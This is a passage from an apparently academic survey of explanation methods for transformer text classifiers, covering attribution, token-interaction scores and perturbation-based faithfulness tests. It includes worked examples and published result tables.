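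Conservation helps find errors such as the collapse at layer normalization, but it doesn't show that the shares are right. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute sizes. If two terms contribute 4 and −1 to a sum, they get 80% and 20% of its relevance, while the usual LRP rule gives them 133% and −33%. Both rules conserve the total, but only the absolute-size rule counts the second term as supporting the result.

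Agreement with leave-one-out is a more informative test, but self-repair affects leave-one-out as well. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the gap between the model's outputs in the two cases. A larger gap means a better ranking. On IMDB, the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP, 6.36 for AttnLRP and only 3.14 for leave-one-out. A long review usually states its verdict several times, so removing one word changes the output little and gives leave-one-out little to rank by. On SST, AttnLRP had a slightly larger gap than CP-LRP, 0.83 against 0.79, despite its much lower agreement with leave-one-out. The LRP variant that agrees less with leave-one-out may well be the better one for finding words that express a verdict together.

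## Token interactions: what a score per token cannot express

A review that calls a film "not good" is negative because of the whole phrase, not either word alone. Suppose a classifier's "positive" logit, measured from its value with both words missing, is 2 with only "good", −0.5 with only "not" and −1.5 with both. The Shapley value gives "good" a score of +0.5, the average of the 2 it adds when "not" is missing and the −1 it adds when "not" is present, so a heatmap would show the word in pale green. Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −1, so its heatmap would show the word in red. A reader can't learn from either heatmap that "good" supports the label by itself and opposes it next to "not".

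The missing information is an interaction, which for two tokens is

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

Here $I$ is −1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 0 = −3, which is how much the effect of "good" changes when "not" appears. If the effects of two tokens simply add up, $I$ is zero.

The interaction is +1 for $x_1 x_2$, 0 for $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ and −1 for $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, so it separates three targets that get identical scores from Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. (Self-repair inside an attention head is also a negative interaction.)

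The definition still leaves open what replaces a missing word and which other words are present when the interaction is measured. The second choice matters because "not" and "good" may interact differently when "acting" is also missing. Larger groups of tokens can interact too, so the number of possible interactions grows quickly with length. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n$ subsets. Nine tokens have 36 pairs and 512 subsets, while 100 tokens have 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ subsets.

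### How wrong single scores must be

For the target $x_1 x_2$, let the two tokens have scores $a$ and $b$. For each subset of tokens, compare the model's output with the sum of the scores of the tokens present, and add up the absolute differences. This is the total insertion error. The empty text contributes nothing, so the total is

$$|a| + |b| + |1 - a - b| \;\ge\; |a + b + (1 - a - b)| = 1$$

No choice of $a$ and $b$ brings the error below 1. An even split gives an error of 1, and so does a blank heatmap, where both scores are 0. Leave-one-out gives each token a score of 1, for an error of 3. A single joint term, worth 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, brings the error to zero.

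*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general bound for self-attributing models, which compute their output as a weighted sum of contributions from parts of the input, so the explanation is built in. In the theorem, each part is one feature, present or absent. The features are split into three sets of equal size, and the target is the product of all features in the first two sets plus the product of all features in the last two. The smallest example is $x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3$. Its lowest possible total error is 2, reached for instance by giving $x_2$ a score of 1 and the other features a score of 0.

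You, Qu and colleagues used linear programming to compute the lower bound for up to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve to the results, and conjectured that the bound grows exponentially. The insertion error for a single product is never more than 1, however long the product is. For that case they measure deletion error instead, comparing the loss from removing each subset with the sum of the removed features' scores.

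The deletion case can be worked out by hand. The features are interchangeable, so equal scores do as well as any others, and for an even number $d$ of features the lowest total error is $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$. This is 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty. The number of subsets grows faster than this total. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, so the average error per subset falls from 0.25 with two features to 0.18 with twenty.

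The insertion totals are even less alarming. With 18 features, a blank heatmap has a total error of 128 across 262,144 subsets, because both products are zero for nearly every subset. The growing totals are therefore weak evidence of how much worse a heatmap gets as texts get longer. It is more useful to know that no choice of scores can bring the error to zero.

Groups remove the bound because a group's score counts only when all its members are present. If the target is a sum of $m$ products, $m$ groups with one score each reproduce it exactly. But any function of $n$ present-or-absent tokens is a sum of at most $2^n$ products, so groups help only if a few of them account for most of the output. A single group containing the whole text also has zero error on a single product, but it gives the reader no information.

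The proof assumes nothing about self-attributing models except that someone adds up one number per feature. It therefore also applies to scores computed after the fact, such as SHAP values for BERT, if a reader takes their sums as predictions of each subset of words' effect on the output. It is not an objection to using the scores only to divide credit fairly.

You, Qu and colleagues define models with one part per feature so that the weights can depend on the whole input. Such a model can give $x_1$ the weight $x_2$ and compute $x_1 x_2$ exactly, so the theorem does not support their conclusion that these models cannot represent even simple polynomials. The error comes from reusing the scores from one input for its subsets. They also describe the difficulty as one of correlated features, but the theorem is about products and assumes no data distribution.

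Their own method turns a trained model into a self-attributing one. An added attention module selects groups that each contain 20% of the tokens, the frozen model makes a prediction from each group alone, and a second module computes a weighted sum of those predictions. On a reading-comprehension task, the new model had an error rate of 36.6% with up to 20 groups, compared with 31.8% for the original BERT. A version with a single group, made up of the tokens scored highest by an older perturbation method called RISE, did equally well. The sum is faithful to the new model by construction, but it doesn't explain how BERT combines the words inside a group.

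### Scoring the links that attention makes

A different approach looks for interactions inside the transformer. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, apply Integrated Gradients to BERT's attention weights instead of its embeddings. They take one layer at a time and multiply all its weights by a fraction $\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 1. At zero, no position receives anything through that layer's attention. At each of 20 steps they compute the gradient of the target with respect to every weight. They then average the gradients and multiply by the actual weight:

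$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij} = A_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

The method gives a score for each link between two positions in each head. A layer's scores add up to the output minus the output with that layer's attention switched off, by the same argument as for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Along the integration path, the attention weights sum to less than 1, which never happens in normal use because the softmax makes them sum to 1. The method takes about one second for 128 tokens on a 2017 graphics card, so running time is not much of an obstacle.

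In one pair of contradictory sentences, links to [SEP] had large attention weights but small scores, while links between "don't" and "I know" had the largest scores. Hao and colleagues also removed heads in order of their scores. Removing the two highest-scoring heads in each layer reduced accuracy drastically, and much more than removing the heads with the largest average attention.

They also used the scores to attack the model, taking high-scoring word combinations from 3,000 examples and inserting them into other texts. BERT recognized 82.87% of the sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, but only 0.80% after they added "with" and "math" to the second sentence. The scores had clearly led them to something the model relies on, but they compared the results only with those for unaltered text, so the experiment doesn't show that words chosen in other ways would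 do less damage.

Two words can have a link without an interaction in the sense defined above, and vice versa. If a head copies "superb" to the position of "acting" and the later layers only add up what they receive, the link gets a large score but the two words don't interact. [CLS] may also collect "not" and "good" through separate links and combine them in its feed-forward block, in which case the two words interact strongly with no link between them.

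### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the observation that an Integrated Gradients score is itself a differentiable function of the input. One can therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time and ask how much token $j$ contributes to the score of token $i$. For two different features this gives

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

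The second derivative measures how the slope for one feature changes as another feature changes. Each feature also has a term for its own effect, which is its Integrated Gradients score minus its interactions with all the other features. All the terms sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

In the $x_1 x_2$ example, with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), the second derivative is 1 everywhere and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ are each 1/4. The pair therefore gets 1/2 in total, and the other half goes to the two tokens as their own effects. This split is hard to defend, because neither token has any effect alone. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) makes the same objection and proposes assigning the effects of single features and pairs directly, and using Integrated Hessians only for effects that involve three or more features.

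Networks built from ReLU units have second derivatives of zero wherever these exist, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, without retraining the network. BERT does not need this replacement because its activation function is already smooth.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was 98.2% confident that "this movie was not bad" is positive after fine-tuning on film reviews, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network was 97.6% confident that the sentence is negative, and it showed mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". This difference in interactions is a plausible explanation for why the transformer does better, but the evidence is only one sentence.

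Computing the interactions between all pairs of tokens in a text takes roughly one second-order backward pass per token at every point on the path. Janizek and colleagues found this far more practical than the Shapley interaction index on a small network with 500 features. They estimated that the index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs, even with sampling.

### Shapley interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index answers the question of what the other tokens should be doing by averaging over all possibilities. It computes the four-term interaction for every subset $S$ of the other tokens and weights the results as the Shapley value does:

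$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

For $x_1 x_2$, the pair gets a score of 1. With three tokens that are all necessary, each pair gets 1/2, because the third token is present in half of the weighted cases. The three pair scores then add up to 3/2, although the output is 1. A later variant, the Shapley–Taylor index, changes the weights to restore completeness, giving each pair 1/3 and each single token 0.

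Exact computation needs the model's output on all $2^n$ subsets. Fourteen tokens already require 16,384 runs, so longer texts need sampling or some shortcut.

### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) replaces the average over all subsets with two cases. Its method, Archipelago, computes each pair's interaction once with all the other tokens present and once with all of them replaced by the reference. It then ranks the pairs by the average of the two squared results. Top pairs that share a token are merged, so "not" with "very" and "very" with "bad" become a group of three. Many runs are used for several pairs, and the whole procedure takes $n^2 + n + 2$ runs for texts of five tokens or more, which is 92 for nine tokens and about a million for 1,000.

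Archipelago then scores a group by running the model on that group alone and subtracting the output for the reference. Tsang and colleagues choose this score because the signs of interactions can be confusing. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the logit by 2, but together they lower it by only 3. Their interaction is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, so a display of interactions would connect two negative words with a positive arc, whereas Archipelago gives the group a score of −3.

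That is easier to read, but the score leaves out the interaction. Two words that each lower the logit by 1.5 and don't interact would also score −3 together. The +1 shows that the second insult adds little to the first, which a developer needs to know to predict the effect of deleting one of them.

To support their choice, Tsang and colleagues compared each method's most extreme phrase scores on BERT with human sentiment ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago, 0.737 for Integrated Gradients summed over the phrase, 0.286 for the Shapley–Taylor index and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. But people rated the phrases in isolation, and Archipelago also runs BERT on them in isolation. We would therefore expect a high correlation from any accurate phrase classifier, and it doesn't show that a phrase has the same effect inside the full sentence.

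### Long inputs

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, even testing every pair is expensive, and nobody can test every subset. Sparse recovery methods assume that only a few combinations matter and try to find them without a complete search. *SPEX* (2025) does this with a Fourier transform for functions of present-or-absent features. The transform rewrites the model's output as a sum of terms, one per subset of tokens, where each term is +1 or −1 according to whether an even or odd number of the subset's tokens is present. For the product of two features,

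$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(1 - \chi_1 - \chi_2 + \chi_{12}\big)$$

with $\chi_1 = 1 - 2x_1$, $\chi_2 = 1 - 2x_2$ and $\chi_{12} = \chi_1 \chi_2$.

If most of the terms are close to zero, carefully chosen patterns of masked tokens reveal the large ones in far fewer than $2^n$ runs. The algorithm can then convert them into Shapley values or interaction scores. One joint term would describe the product, but *SPEX* gives a good reason to use Fourier terms instead, which is that small errors in the model's outputs stay small. Computing an interaction among ten tokens directly means adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so if each is off by up to 0.01, the result can be off by 10.

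According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX handles about 1,000 features, while an earlier general framework for interactions is limited to about 20. *ProxySPEX* aims to need fewer runs of the language model. A proxy model that takes less compute can approximate the language model, and decision trees suit this purpose because an algorithm can extract their Fourier terms directly. The extracted interactions describe the proxy, so one has to check that it predicts the language model's outputs on masked texts it wasn't fitted to.

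The approach depends on sparsity. *ProxySPEX* cites research which found that transformers have sparse Fourier spectra, but the assumption would fail for a text in which hundreds of weak combinations matter.

The methods differ in what they measure as well as in cost:

| Method | What it scores | Computation for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention attribution | Links between positions, per head | 20 gradient passes per layer |
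| Integrated Hessians | Pairs, along a path from the reference | About $n$ second-order passes per point on the path |
| Shapley interaction indices | Pairs, averaged over all subsets of the rest | $2^n$ runs if exact |
| Archipelago | Merged groups, run alone | About $n^2$ runs |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | Subsets of any size | Depends on how many terms are large |

### Tests on models that had to learn a grammar

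Testing whether these methods recover the right interactions requires a model whose interactions are known. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to tell correct strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones, until the networks made no errors on the training or test strings. They argue that such a network must have learned the language's rule, because no shortcut would get every string right.

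In the first language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. In the second, two types of brackets must nest properly, so each opening bracket interacts with the one that closes it. For each token with a correct partner, Jumelet and Zuidema checked how high that partner ranked among all possible partners. The result is 1 if the correct partner always ranks first and about 0.5 if the scores are random. They published results for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, but report similar ones for transformers.

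They then applied the methods to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They treated a word's parent in a syntax tree as its "correct" partner. The table also includes group ablation, which removes two tokens together and records the change.

| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: correct strings | Identical symbols: corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type | English: zeros |
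|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The words after each colon describe the reference. The choice of reference matters at least as much as the choice of method. When the reference was vectors of zeros, every method in the table made mistakes on both artificial languages. When the reference came from real strings, the two Shapley indices found the identical symbols every time, while Archipelago and Integrated Hessians succeeded with one kind of string and failed badly with the other.

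For brackets, the best reference replaced each bracket with the other type. Replacing both brackets in a matched pair keeps the string correct, while replacing only one breaks it, which is probably why this reference worked so well. Nobody knows what the equivalent would be for English. A more general reference, which fills the gaps with brackets that fit those still present, came close, at 0.99 for both Shapley indices.

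The first language is an easy test because no symbol after the second matters. Adding two single-token scores would also rank the right pair first, and group ablation succeeds there without measuring an interaction. The bracket language is a harder test because every bracket matters, and Archipelago did poorly on it, scoring at most 0.55 with any reference. This may be because Archipelago merges overlapping pairs. A string is correct only if all its pairs match, so every pair interacts with every other, and merging them leaves one large group.

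Tsang and colleagues had reported the reverse. On artificial functions of 40 features, Archipelago detected every interaction, while the Shapley indices scored about 0.5, no better than chance, on three of the four functions. Those three contained conditions that require up to 20 features to take particular values at once. Exact Shapley indices would give a non-zero score to every pair of features in a 20-feature condition, so the failure presumably came from sampling, which is necessary with 40 features. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and the Shapley indices seem to be the better measure when it is feasible to compute them exactly, which in practice means on short texts.

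The English results are harder to interpret. Using zeros as the reference worked worst for brackets but gave some of the highest scores for RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalization problem, meaning that success on a small model with a known rule may not predict success on a large one. The methods may also have been right, and RoBERTa may rely less on syntax trees than linguists do. Alignment with the tree correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's judgement of a sentence, and a syntax tree is the kind of human-made standard that Jacovi and Goldberg reject as evidence of faithfulness.

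### Fitting interactions on a page

A heatmap of nine words shows nine scores. Showing all their pairwise interactions takes another 36 numbers, and for a paragraph of 100 tokens it takes 4,950. All the published displays therefore leave out most interactions. Tsang and colleagues show the groups formed by the three strongest pairs. Hao and colleagues draw a tree from the words up to [CLS], and in all but the last layer they keep only links that score more than 40% of that layer's maximum. The tree is readable, but the discarded links may matter together, and the reader cannot see how much they contributed to the output.

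The sign of an interaction is also easy to misread. Janizek and colleagues found that negative adjectives interacted positively with one another in DistilBERT, and they concede that this looks counter-intuitive. A reader who takes a positive interaction to mean praise will misread it. It would help to print the interaction next to the separate and joint effects. For example, if "bad" and "awful" each have an effect of −2 alone and −3 together, the interaction is +1.

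Interaction scores aren't always worth computing. To check, a developer can hide a few hundred random sets of tokens, run the model on each version, and compare its outputs with the sums of the single-token scores. If they agree closely, an ordinary heatmap describes the model's response to such masking well enough. If they don't, the developer can add the strongest interaction, repeat the comparison to see how much the error falls, and stop when the next interaction no longer helps much.

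## Perturbation experiments: removing the tokens a method calls important

Most published tests of faithfulness remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and record how far the prediction falls. These tests need no human-made answer keys and work on any model that someone can run, but they check only the order of the scores. Hiding random sets of tokens and comparing the outputs with sums of scores tests the size of every score.

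### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that most later work uses. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text $x$, and $r$ for the set of top-scored tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

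Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the top tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only the top tokens, so lower is better. Suppose the film-review classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.985 for "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", 0.585 without "superb" and 0.955 for "superb" alone. A heatmap that ranks "superb" highest then has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.03.

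Both results depend on how many tokens count as the top ones. One option in ERASER is the average number of tokens that people marked in the dataset. The other is to average over several cut-offs, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $r_0$ is empty and each later $r_k$ contains more of the ranking. Take two heatmaps of the review that agree on the top three words but not on their order, and remove one word at a time:

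| Words removed | Probability, "superb" ranked first | Probability, "acting" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.935 |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| AOPC | 0.375 | 0.29 |

The two curves end at the same point, but the first heatmap gets the higher AOPC because it ranks the decisive word higher. ERASER uses cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero, so even a perfect ranking can't score above 5/6, or about 0.83.

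The tests also penalize methods that don't report whether a token counts for or against the prediction. A method that ranks tokens only by the size of their effect might put "thin" second, even though removing "thin" makes the model more confident in "positive".

### The first comparisons

DeYoung and colleagues compared three methods and random scores on a BERT model with a recurrent network and one attention layer on top. "Attention" means the weights of that added layer. Each cell gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency:

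| Method | Film reviews | FEVER (checking claims) | MultiRC (reading comprehension) | e-SNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.029 / 0.081 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

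LIME won on both measures on every dataset where BERT could be used. But LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with words removed, and the test also removes words, so it tends to favor LIME. Attention was no better than random on FEVER. On the film reviews, it agreed best with the passages people marked, which fits the suspicion that attention is more plausible than faithful.

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, testing gradient methods, occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values on three datasets with a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer. To assess faithfulness, they masked tokens in order of score, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and measured how fast the model's performance fell. Gradient methods did best overall, but that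 ranking also counted other properties, such as agreement with human annotations, so it doesn't directly contradict the ERASER result.

### Texts unlike anything in training

Removing a token can leave a fragment like "The plot is thin but the acting is", which no one would submit as a review. If the probability of "positive" then falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the broken sentence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Training doesn't determine what a model does with such inputs, so its outputs on them partly reflect arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights, and a heatmap that scores well on them may describe those factors.

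The random row in the table above is a partial control. Deleting random words also breaks sentences, so the row measures how much damage deletion does on average, but it can't show whether deleting the top-ranked words does a different kind of damage, for instance because a sentence's grammar more often depends on them.

One reply is to retrain the model on the altered texts. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), scores the pixels in every training and test image, removes the top-scored share from each, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the attribution method found features that carry information about the label. Several popular methods, including plain gradients and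 Integrated Gradients, did no better than random removal.

Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it also replaces the model being explained. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and the original classifier uses only "superb". A faithful method gives "superb" the highest score, so it is removed. The retrained classifier learns to use "excellent" instead, accuracy stays the same, and the method wrongly appears unfaithful under ROAR. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) address this with a recursive version in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask a small share of the tokens, retrain, compute new scores with the new model, and repeat. In this example, the second round would mask "excellent". They tested RoBERTa and a recurrent network with attention across eight datasets and found that a method's faithfulness depends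 on both the model and the task.

Even the recursive version tests a method on a series of models, only the first of which is the model we want to explain. It also needs a full training run for each step and each method, which rules it out for large language models. The masks can also leak the label. If a method masks a word near the end of positive reviews and near the start of negative ones, the new classifier can infer the label from the position of the mask.

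The other reply is to train the model once so that it can handle missing words. Hase and colleagues train on randomly masked texts alongside the full ones. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do the same during fine-tuning, masking anywhere from none to all of a text's tokens. They tried this on 16 datasets and used statistical tests to check that masked texts were no longer unusual inputs for the model. This seems the better remedy, because the model being tested is the same one that makes the predictions. But it works only for developers who control the training, and it explains the mask-trained model rather than the one they would have trained otherwise.

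### Better scores from the same heatmaps

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency can improve greatly while its predictions and explanations on ordinary test texts stay the same. Their trick works because full texts, top words alone and texts without their top words look different from one another.

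Suppose someone adds a detector in front of the film-review classifier. Full reviews pass through as before. If the input looks like a few isolated top words, the system repeats the prediction it would make for a full review. If it looks like a review with words removed, the system returns a probability of zero for that label. Comprehensiveness rises to 0.985 and sufficiency drops to about 0, although every heatmap is unchanged.

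The trick changes the model, so it does little to undermine a comparison of two attribution methods on one fixed, untampered model. It is a much more serious problem for claims that one model is easier to explain than another, and for developers who train a model to do well on these measures. A model can score better by learning how to handle text with tokens removed, without changing how it reads whole reviews.

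### Scores from different models

Models also differ without any trickery in how much they react to missing words. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that this makes raw AOPC values misleading across models. For each model and input, they look for the orderings of tokens that give the lowest and highest possible AOPC, and rescale:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

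Suppose a method scores 0.30 on a model where scores can range from 0.05 to 0.40, and 0.45 on a more brittle model where they can range from 0.20 to 0.90. The method's raw score is better on the second model, but after rescaling to each model's range, it scores 0.71 on the first and 0.36 on the second. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found that this correction can radically change results, which casts doubt on earlier comparisons between models.

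An exact search is feasible only for short texts. Nine words can be deleted in 362,880 different orders, but these orders produce only 512 different subsets of the words, so 512 runs of the model are enough. For longer texts, the search is approximate. Rescaling never changes which of two methods does better on a single text, but it can change which does better on average over many texts, because it gives texts where deletion barely changes the model's output as much weight as the others.

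Normalization doesn't make the altered texts more natural. The highest AOPC may come from an ordering that happens to produce texts the model handles badly, and a method then gets a lower normalized score for not producing that ordering.

### Removing tokens at random, in proportion to their scores

All of these measures use only the ranking of the tokens and ignore how far apart their scores are. Soft-NC and Soft-NS (normalized soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency), which Zhao and Shan (2024) adapted for generative models, use the scores themselves, which must first be between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Soft-NC does the reverse, so a token with a score of 0.9 is zeroed out in 90% of the draws.

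The test then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome:

$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \big(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\big)^2}$$

For example, the distance between (0.98, 0.02) and (0.5, 0.5) is 0.45. Write $D_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero, $D_{\text{keep}}$ for the distance after the Soft-NS draw and $D_{\text{remove}}$ for the distance after the Soft-NC draw. Then

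$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Higher is better for both. The soft version was meant partly to avoid unnatural inputs, but the form given here hardly does so, because each draw still replaces whole embeddings with zeros.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more basic flaw. The expected number of tokens the test keeps is the sum of the scores. Scores of (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) keep 1.8 tokens on average. Their squares, (0.81, 0.36, 0.09), rank the tokens in the same order but keep only 1.26. The first heatmap has an advantage on Soft-NS because the model receives more of the text, and on Soft-NC because the test removes more of it. A heatmap that gives every token a score of 1 gets a perfect Soft-NS, since every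 token is kept, and a Soft-NC of 1, since every token is removed, even though it doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter from those that don't.

This happened on IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where random scores had a higher Soft-NS than every method except Huang and Chan's own. Random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, compared with 18 words and 0.089 for Integrated Gradients and 8 words and 0.032 for Value Zeroing. Huang and Chan's method kept 62 words.

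Their correction raises all scores in a heatmap to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With $\pi = 0.42$, $\alpha$ is 2 for the scores (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and 1 for their squares. Both sets become (0.81, 0.36, 0.09), so they get the same result, as they should. The corrected measures, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, repeat this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws at each, and take the area under the resulting curve.

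The corrected test has two versions. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes its attention weights on the altered text. With fixed routing, it reuses the weights from the original text, so removing a token takes away only the content that other positions would have collected from it. If "not" makes a later head attend to "bad", removing "not" ends that effect only under dynamic routing. Dynamic routing therefore better shows what happens when a word is really missing, while fixed routing suits methods that treat attention as a constant.

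### Corrected scores on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, and test it with their own measure. For each token, Grad-ELLM multiplies the token's value vector by the gradient of the next-token logit with respect to the attention block's output, then by a weight based on the match between query and key. Instead of applying a softmax, it rescales these matches to between 0 and 1, which spreads the scores over more tokens. It then sets negative results to zero and sums over several layers.

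They compared Grad-ELLM with seven other methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used three classification datasets and two free-generation datasets, repeating the test every five generated tokens on the latter. With dynamic routing, Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, at 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. DeepLIFT was second, at 0.887 and 0.517. No method dominated on π-Soft-NS.

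Several facts weaken the first result. Huang and Chan chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures on which the methods were compared, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. The larger of the two leads also depends on a single dataset, the yes/no questions of BoolQ. On one of the models, Soft-NC values were between 1.6 and 2.4 on BoolQ and below 0.9 on the other datasets. Soft-NC divides by the effect of zeroing the whole input, so it can exceed 1 when that effect is small. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on that model is about 0.55, behind Value Zeroing and raw attention at about 0.57.

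More troublingly, random scores did well on SST2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews. They had the highest π-Soft-NC on one model, and only Grad-ELLM beat them on the other. With Llama, most methods beat random scores on this dataset only when $\pi$ was above about one half. Huang and Chan leave open whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods misidentify the most important tokens.

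The results differ when tokens are simply deleted in order of score. On SST2 with Llama, the prediction flipped sooner under Value Zeroing (an area of 0.346) and last-layer attention (0.331) than under random deletion (0.287). Plain gradients (0.274) were slightly worse than random. Across the three classification datasets, raw attention was the best method on Mistral in this test. The derivations from the architecture show that attention weights don't accurately measure how much each token contributes, but they can still rank the important tokens near the top.

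When routing was fixed, the ranking changed again, and gradient times input, DeepLIFT and plain gradients had the three highest averages on π-Soft-NS for both models. No method consistently won on π-Soft-NC. Gradient methods estimate the effects of small changes to the original text, and fixed routing keeps the model closer to its state on that text. Which method scores best therefore depends on which effects of removal the test allows.

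### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* reports a clearer win, again for its own method. The method, LTP, needs only one forward and one backward pass. It starts from the output matrix's row for the target token and carries this vector backwards through the model, holding the normalizations constant. At each attention head, half of the result comes from the path through the value vectors and a quarter each from the queries and keys. The feed-forward block in Llama multiplies two quantities, and each gets half. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position.

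The tests zero the embeddings of the top-scored tokens (disruption) or of all other tokens (recovery), and measure the probability of the correct next token. They correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table shows the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so higher is better:

| Method | Known 1000 (facts to complete) | SQuAD (questions about a passage) | IMDb (film reviews) |
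|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
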